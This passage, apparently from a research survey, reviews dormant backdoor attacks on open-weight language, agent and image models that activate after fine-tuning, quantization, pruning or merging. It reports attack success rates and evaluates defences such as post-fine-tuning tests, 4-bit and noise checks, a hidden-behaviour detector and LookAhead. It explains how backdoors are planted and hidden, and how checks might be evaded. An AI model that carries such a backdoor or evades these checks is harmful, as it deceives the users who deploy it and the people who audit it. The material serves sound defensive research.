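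Evidence on the effect of model size is limited. The weakest of the three results comes from the middle-sized model, but the models belong to different families, so size may not explain the difference. The largest compromised models in the study have 8 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues say they stopped there because of the computation required, and Gloaguen and colleagues give the same reason for stopping at 3 billion. Results for other attacks suggest caution about extrapolating to larger or smaller models. In the survey's own tests, Li and colleagues found that attack success did not consistently rise or fall with model size. One attack, which carries a backdoor from one language to another, was nearly perfect on larger models in earlier reports but failed completely on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters.

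### Agents that take harmful actions

Lee and colleagues also extended the attack to agents, which are models that call software tools or operate a screen. They paired each training input with one safe action and one harmful action. They trained the released model to take the safe action, rather than to match a clean teacher, and trained the simulated fine-tuned copy to take the harmful one.

They planted three kinds of harmful behaviour in each agent at once. The tool-using agents were trained to commit cybercrime, disinformation and fraud. The agents that operate a screen were trained to mishandle personal data, open unknown files or software, and fall for phishing pages. The table shows the percentage of harmful actions on held-out cases of the planted kinds and on tests the attacker had not trained for.

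| Agent | Planted kinds, at release | Planted kinds, after | Separate test, at release | Separate test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (tools) | 1.0% | 98.7% | 27.0% | 89.0% |
| Granite-4.2-8B (tools) | 0.3% | 97.3% | 26.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (screen) | 10.5% | 81.6% | 36.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (screen) | 9.6% | 87.9% | 7.0% | 41.0% |

The paper's headline figure of 93.9% is the average of the two "after" results for Qwen3-4B. All three planted behaviours activated together in every agent, and the harmful behaviour also appeared with unfamiliar tools and in unfamiliar situations.

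The main test for the tool-using agents, InjecAgent, measures whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the text that its tools return. A high score means that the agent no longer resists such instructions, but somebody still has to plant one where the agent will read it. Three of the four agents also acted harmfully in 26% to 36% of the separate test cases before any fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues did not fine-tune clean agents for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the rise on these tests ordinary fine-tuning would have caused. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to explain a jump from 1% to almost 99% on the planted kinds. Some of the screen-agent results also rest on very few cases. For example, the percentages imply that Qwen3-VL-8B's 100% on phishing comes from only 14 examples.

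The agents turned harmful after only 100 steps of user fine-tuning, or about 800 examples. The learning rate was 1e-5 for Granite and 2e-5 for the other three agents. In the advertising test on Llama, a learning rate of 1e-5 had kept the behaviour below 5%, whereas Granite reached 97.3% at the same rate. The two attacks differ in too many ways to show why, but a low learning rate is not a dependable protection.

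### Image models

Li and colleagues report almost perfect activation under LoRA in image models, while Jin and colleagues found that FAB itself works badly on images. These results don't necessarily conflict, because both groups were studying a different kind of behaviour from FAB's advertising.

Their attacks need an input trigger, a faint pattern that makes the fine-tuned model assign the attacker's label to a picture. This response is probably easier to preserve through fine-tuning than advertising is. A user's clean pictures don't contain the pattern, so training on them does little to remove the response directly, whereas clean text can teach a model to answer ordinary questions without mentioning a brand. Consistent with this, FAB's keyword version was six times as effective as plain advertising after training on CodeAlpaca. However, the attacker has to get the pattern into pictures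 that the deployed model will see.

The baseline success rate is also different, because a model that ignores the pattern will still give the attacker's label to some pictures. With only two possible labels, that could be about half of them.

In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li and colleagues attacked CLIP, a model that links images and text. They rehearsed the fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large photo dataset, while the simulated users fine-tuned on five other datasets, including pets, flowers and food. With LoRA, the attack's success rate was below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% afterwards on all five. When they varied the user's settings on one dataset, the rate never fell below 94%. Full fine-tuning gave 96.5%, slightly less than LoRA, whereas in FAB it gave a higher rate than LoRA.

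Li and colleagues attribute activation to regularities in how training updates a model's parameters. It is puzzling, then, that the attack still reached 94.1% with prompt tuning, which trains a small added input and normally leaves the original weights frozen. They also claim that the attacker needs no knowledge of the user's task, but the target label in their tests was the first class in each dataset, and they don't explain how an attacker would know it.

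Jin and colleagues tested FAB against their own attack, Poison-then-Hide, on image encoders. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the user trains a classifier on top. They adapted FAB to use an image trigger and tried it in five combinations of model and user task:

| Model and user task | FAB before fine-tuning | FAB after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 99.9% | 52.3% |
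| ResNet-50, aerial scenes | 97.3% | 22.4% |
| CLIP, aerial scenes | 100.0% | 2.0% |
| ResNet-50, tissue slides | 63.3% | 97.4% |
| CLIP, tissue slides | 100.0% | 59.9% |

In four of the five cases, the backdoor was fully visible at release and fine-tuning weakened it. The 2.0% for CLIP on aerial scenes is about the rate expected from guessing among 45 labels. The backdoor strengthened only in ResNet-50 on tissue slides, and that model's ImageNet accuracy at release was conspicuously low, at 30.4% compared with 75.7% for the Poison-then-Hide version.

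This is weak evidence against the original FAB, because Jin and colleagues adapted a rival method to a purpose its inventors never tried. The "before" figures are also hard to interpret, because the released FAB models did no better than guessing on clean pictures from the user's task. They may have been giving the attacker's label to almost every picture, with or without the pattern.

Poison-then-Hide works in three stages. First, the attacker fine-tunes several copies of a clean encoder on data like the user's and searches for a pattern that fools the copies but not the original. Second, the attacker trains the encoder on the user's likely task and the backdoor together. Third, the attacker trains it to ignore the pattern. On aerial scenes, the attack's success rate rose from almost zero to 87.1% with ResNet-50, and from 6.1% to 60.4% with CLIP. On images of house numbers, a single LoRA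 run gave a success rate of 55.0%, about the same as full fine-tuning.

The attack depends much more on the user's data than on the training method. When the attacker prepared for photographed house numbers but the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the trigger changed the label of only 0.04% of the pictures it could have affected. In a separate test, Jin and colleagues added clean, correctly labelled copies of the attacker's poisoned pictures to the user's data. The attack's success rate was 99.7% with none of these copies, 7.2% with three-quarters of them, and zero with all of them. Alpaca may have protected the advertising models in a similar way.

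## Checks, defences and the open-weight supply chain

Safety tests usually examine a model's weights as published, but many users change the weights before deploying the model, so the test results may no longer apply. FAB exploits this gap through fine-tuning, and other attacks exploit it through changes that involve no training.

### Quantization, pruning and merging

People often shrink a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Quantization stores each weight at lower numerical precision, such as 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero. People also merge several models fine-tuned from the same original, combining their weights in the hope of combining their skills.

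*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that pruning can activate a dormant behaviour. An attacker estimates which weights a user's software will remove, plants the behaviour in weights that will probably stay, and uses some of the weights likely to be removed to cancel it out. Pruning then removes the weights that were suppressing the behaviour.

The researchers tested the three pruning methods built into vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Their compromised Qwen2.5-7B complied with 9.3% of harmful requests before pruning, close to the original model's 7.7%. After pruning, it complied with between 50.7% and 95.7%, depending on the method and amount of pruning. Pruning also weakened the original model's refusals, but its compliance rate never exceeded 29.0%. The attack was less reliable at making models mention McDonald's. After pruning,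 the compromised Llama-3.1-8B did so in 4.7% to 98.8% of its answers.

Several kinds of change can also activate the planted behaviour in a single compromised model. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained models against approximations of quantization, pruning and merging that take little compute, much as FAB uses random noise to stand in for unknown fine-tuning settings. They built 12 compromised models, one for each combination of four language models and three planted behaviours, and changed each in 13 ways. The attack success rate exceeded 20% in 137 of the 156 cases, and it was at least 50% in about two-thirds of them. Before any change, no compromised model's rate was more than 8 percentage points above the original model's.

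Fine-tuning also activated some of these models, although the attacker had not simulated it. Zhan and colleagues took a Llama-3.1-8B with dormant McDonald's advertising and fine-tuned it on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model mentioned the brand in 71% of its answers after 100 steps and in 46% after 1,500. Fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca produced no mentions at any reported step, possibly because CodeAlpaca trains the model to answer instructions without advertising, whereas WikiText does not. The learning rate was 1e-5, at which fine-tuning had barely activated FAB's advertising.

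### Testing the model after fine-tuning

The most direct check is to test the model that will be deployed. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend this for fine-tuned models and note that the planted behaviours emerged after only a few hundred training steps. A user can therefore test early, before paying for the whole training run, and again at the end.

How well testing works depends on whether the tester knows what to look for. Standard sets of harmful requests will reveal a jailbroken model if the tester has a clean baseline model to compare it with. Users will soon notice if a model refuses harmless questions.

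Advertising is harder to spot. If 12% of the model's answers mention the planted brand, a tester who reads 50 answers has a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one mention. If only 0.4% do, the chance is about 18%, and a single mention of a hamburger chain would hardly seem suspicious.

A better approach might be to ask the model the same everyday questions before and after fine-tuning, then have a program list the names and phrases that have become much more common. The tester wouldn't need to guess the brand. This would probably catch FAB's plain advertising at the higher rates, but not the version that depends on a keyword, unless one of the questions contained it.

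### Quantization and noise as shortcuts

Before fine-tuning a model, a user can check it by changing the weights in a way that takes less compute than fine-tuning and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Gloaguen and colleagues tried quantization and random noise on Llama-3.2-1B with the advertising behaviour. They tested the full attack and two reduced versions, one trained without the noise term and one without the simulated fine-tuning. The table shows how often each model mentioned the brand.

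| Change to the released model | Full FAB | FAB without noise term | FAB without simulated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 4-bit quantization | 91.8% | 55.5% | 0.9% |
| Noise, size 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Noise, size 1 | 11.6% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Noise, size 2 | 99.1% | 94.5% | 2.5% |
| Noise, size 3 | 97.7% | 95.6% | 19.4% |

Both shortcuts expose the full attack far more clearly than fine-tuning, which produced a rate of at most 48.3% on this model in the main experiment. However, the change to the weights must be large enough. Rounding to 8 bits or adding noise at half the unit size presumably moves the weights too little to matter, so a tester who tried only one of these would wrongly conclude that the model was clean.

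Anyone who downloads this model and quantizes it to 4 bits to save memory will get the advertising without fine-tuning anything. LoRA users may also be less safe than the weak results for LoRA suggested. Many people save memory by training LoRA matrices on top of a 4-bit model, and the quantization alone might activate the behaviour, though Gloaguen and colleagues did not test this combination.

It is unclear how well these checks work beyond one small model and one behaviour. For jailbreaks, the tester would again need to compare against a clean model, because compression can weaken safeguards by itself, as it did in the original Qwen2.5-7B. The 4-bit check also misses some other attacks. When Zhan and colleagues reproduced the earlier pruning attack, pruning activated it in 67% of answers, but 4-bit quantization did so in only 8%.

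An attacker who expected these checks could try to defeat them by adding terms to the FAB objective. It already contains a term that keeps the released weights clean, and similar terms could cover quantized and noisy copies. Attacks can be designed to activate only after a specific change to the model. In another experiment, Zhan and colleagues trained a model to respond only to merging, and it inserted advertising in every answer after merging and in none after quantization or pruning.

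Evading the checks would probably weaken the backdoor, though, because much of FAB's strength comes from training the model to misbehave under noise, and the attacker would now have to train it to behave normally under noise. Leaving out the noise term isn't enough to evade them, since a model trained without it still advertised in 55.5% of answers in the 4-bit check. Gloaguen and colleagues did not test an attacker who actively suppresses the behaviour in the copies being checked, so a clean result from either check is much less informative than a positive one.

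### Would a general backdoor detector help?

Some detectors look for hidden behaviours without assuming what the behaviour is. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect model with a public model that they assume to be clean. ("Activation" in their title means the numbers that pass between a model's layers, not the appearance of a dormant behaviour.) The method has three steps:

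1. Run the suspect model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its internal numbers.
2. Fine-tune the clean model until its own numbers match them closely.
3. Run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for those where the numbers still differ.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not include the backdoor's trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. Prompts on topics related to the trigger also tend to stand out, which gives an auditor a lead. For a model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, questions about Harry Potter stood out even when they showed no sign of obsession.

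The researchers tested 12 suspect models, including eight with backdoors, one that deliberately underperformed on tests and one that cheated on coding tasks. The detector did better than chance on all of them, although its signal for political censorship was weak. None of the 12 had a behaviour that fine-tuning activates.

The method seems unlikely to catch FAB. Before fine-tuning, the released model behaves normally on every kind of prompt, so there may be no unusual prompts to find. After fine-tuning, plain advertising appears in answers to everyday questions, and the clean model would learn to imitate that too. Haselhorst and colleagues exclude behaviours without a narrow trigger. The method might work on FAB's keyword version after fine-tuning, but nobody has reported trying it.

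### LookAhead

A user can also try to stop the behaviour from activating. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* proposes a defence called LookAhead, which relies on the fact that the released model has to behave safely for the attack to go unnoticed. The model's own safe responses can therefore serve as a reference, so the user does not need a clean copy of the model.

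Before fine-tuning, the user collects 50 harmful requests from public safety tests and records the released model's response to each, which for a chat model is normally a refusal. The same model then rewrites each request as a harmless one on the same subject. For example, a request to install software from an untrusted link becomes a request to open the official download page. The user keeps only the pairs for which the model responds differently to the two versions.

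During fine-tuning, LookAhead previews each update before applying it. It makes a trial change to the weights, moving each one by a fixed amount in the direction that the user's training data favours. It then checks two things at these trial weights: whether the recorded refusal has become less likely for the harmful request, and whether it has become more likely for the harmless version. Either change adds a penalty to the training loss:

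task loss + μ · average of [max(0, h(θ′) − h(θ₀)) + max(0, b(θ₀) − b(θ′))]

Here θ₀ is the released weights and θ′ is the trial weights. h is the loss of the recorded response on the harmful request, and b is its loss on the harmless version. A lower loss means the model is more likely to give that response. μ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose refusing a harmful request has a loss of 0.2 at release. If the loss rises to 0.5 at the trial weights, refusal has become less likely and the penalty is 0.3. If it falls to 0.1, refusal has become more likely and there is no penalty. The second term works in the opposite direction, to keep the defence from making the model refuse everything.

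Lee and colleagues tested LookAhead on the compromised models they had built. For the agents, the table gives the average of two tests of harmful actions, one covering the kinds of action that were planted and the other covering different cases.

| Model | Harmful, no defence | Harmful, LookAhead | Task score, no defence | Task score, LookAhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.5% | 1.0% | 61.6 | 62.5 |
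| Qwen3-4B | 61.5% | 1.0% | 72.5 | 74.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 82.5% | 2.0% | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-4B (tools) | 93.9% | 3.5% | 85.9 | 85.5 |
| Granite-4.2-8B (tools) | 90.2% | 13.0% | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (screen) | 80.3% | 14.2% | 70.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (screen) | 64.5% | 0.0% | 67.7 | 67.9 |

The results are impressive, and the defence barely reduced task performance. The averages for agents hide some variation. Granite's 13.0% combines 0.0% on the planted kinds of harm with 26.0% on the separate test, the same rate as before fine-tuning. LookAhead prevented the activation on that test but did not fix the agent's existing weakness.

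Much simpler defences also suppress the behaviour. When Lee and colleagues added the recorded refusals to the user's training data, the three chat models complied with at most 0.5% of harmful requests. But they also refused between 20% and 56% of harmless requests. LookAhead's main advantage is that models trained with it refused fewer harmless requests, between 2.0% and 7.6%.

Users can apply LookAhead without knowing whether the model is compromised. On a clean Qwen3-4B, it cut compliance with harmful requests after maths training from 9.5% to 0.0%. It also lowered the maths score slightly, from 73.2 to 71.1, and raised refusals of harmless requests from 3.6% to 9.6%. That seems a reasonable trade for anyone who cares about keeping the safeguards.

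The defence depends on the quality of the recorded responses, especially for agents that operate a screen. When Lee and colleagues replaced half of the recorded examples with harmful ones, the chat model still complied with only 3.0% of harmful requests, but the screen agent took harmful actions in 49.1% of cases. None of the attacks they tested was designed to evade LookAhead. An attacker could use the same public safety tests and try to keep the model's responses to them stable while its other responses changed.

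LookAhead has a bigger limitation with FAB, which is that it needs a list of harmful requests. No such list exists for advertising, because the planted brand can appear in an answer to any question. Lee and colleagues tested only harmful text and harmful actions.

One of their side experiments suggests a possible adaptation. When they replaced the harmful requests with ordinary questions and answers, compliance with harmful requests in the compromised Qwen3-4B still fell from 61.5% to 5.5%. Ordinary answers might also suppress advertising, which fine-tuning on Alpaca's everyday questions barely activated. A user could record the released model's answers to a few dozen everyday questions and penalise updates that make those answers less likely. The user would not need to know the brand, but this approach is untested.

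### Scans, signatures and real cases

Ordinary software security offers little protection against FAB. Malware scans look for harmful code in a model's files, but FAB changes only the values of the weights, and nobody can tell from a billion numbers what a model will do after fine-tuning. A model-sharing site would have to run the model to learn anything about its behaviour, and run altered copies to find a dormant backdoor.

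The 4-bit check is worth trying at that stage because it requires no training. A site could quantize each upload, run a standard safety test on the quantized model and compare the results with the original's. This might catch a careless attacker who had planted a jailbreak. Haselhorst and colleagues also hope to automate their detector to run on every upload, but have not yet done so.

A valid digital signature shows who published a set of weights and that nobody has altered them since. This protects downloaders against an impostor who tampers with a well-known company's model and uploads it under the company's name. It does not show that the model is safe, because an attacker can also sign a compromised model.

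Provenance records describe where a model came from and how its publisher trained it, but an attacker can truthfully name the original model and leave out the malicious training. A record is stronger evidence if outsiders can repeat the training and obtain the same weights, but that takes a lot of computing power and access to all the training data.

Signatures and records still help users decide whom to trust. A user who downloads a model directly from its original developer has to trust only that developer, but one who starts from a stranger's fine-tuned version, perhaps because it handles Galician better, has to trust the stranger too. A user who merges models has to trust the publisher of every model in the merge.

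Gloaguen and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Zhan and colleagues all studied models they had compromised themselves. None of their papers, the latest from October 2026, reports that anyone has used such an attack in practice. But the researchers did not search model-sharing sites for compromised models, so this is weak evidence that none are in circulation.

A real case could also be hard to recognise. A user whose model starts to misbehave after fine-tuning would probably suspect the training data or the settings, and might fix the problem without telling anyone. Gloaguen and colleagues ask users to report unexpected behaviour on the site where they found the model. If several people fine-tuned the same model on unrelated data and all saw the same brand appear, the model itself would be the most likely cause.
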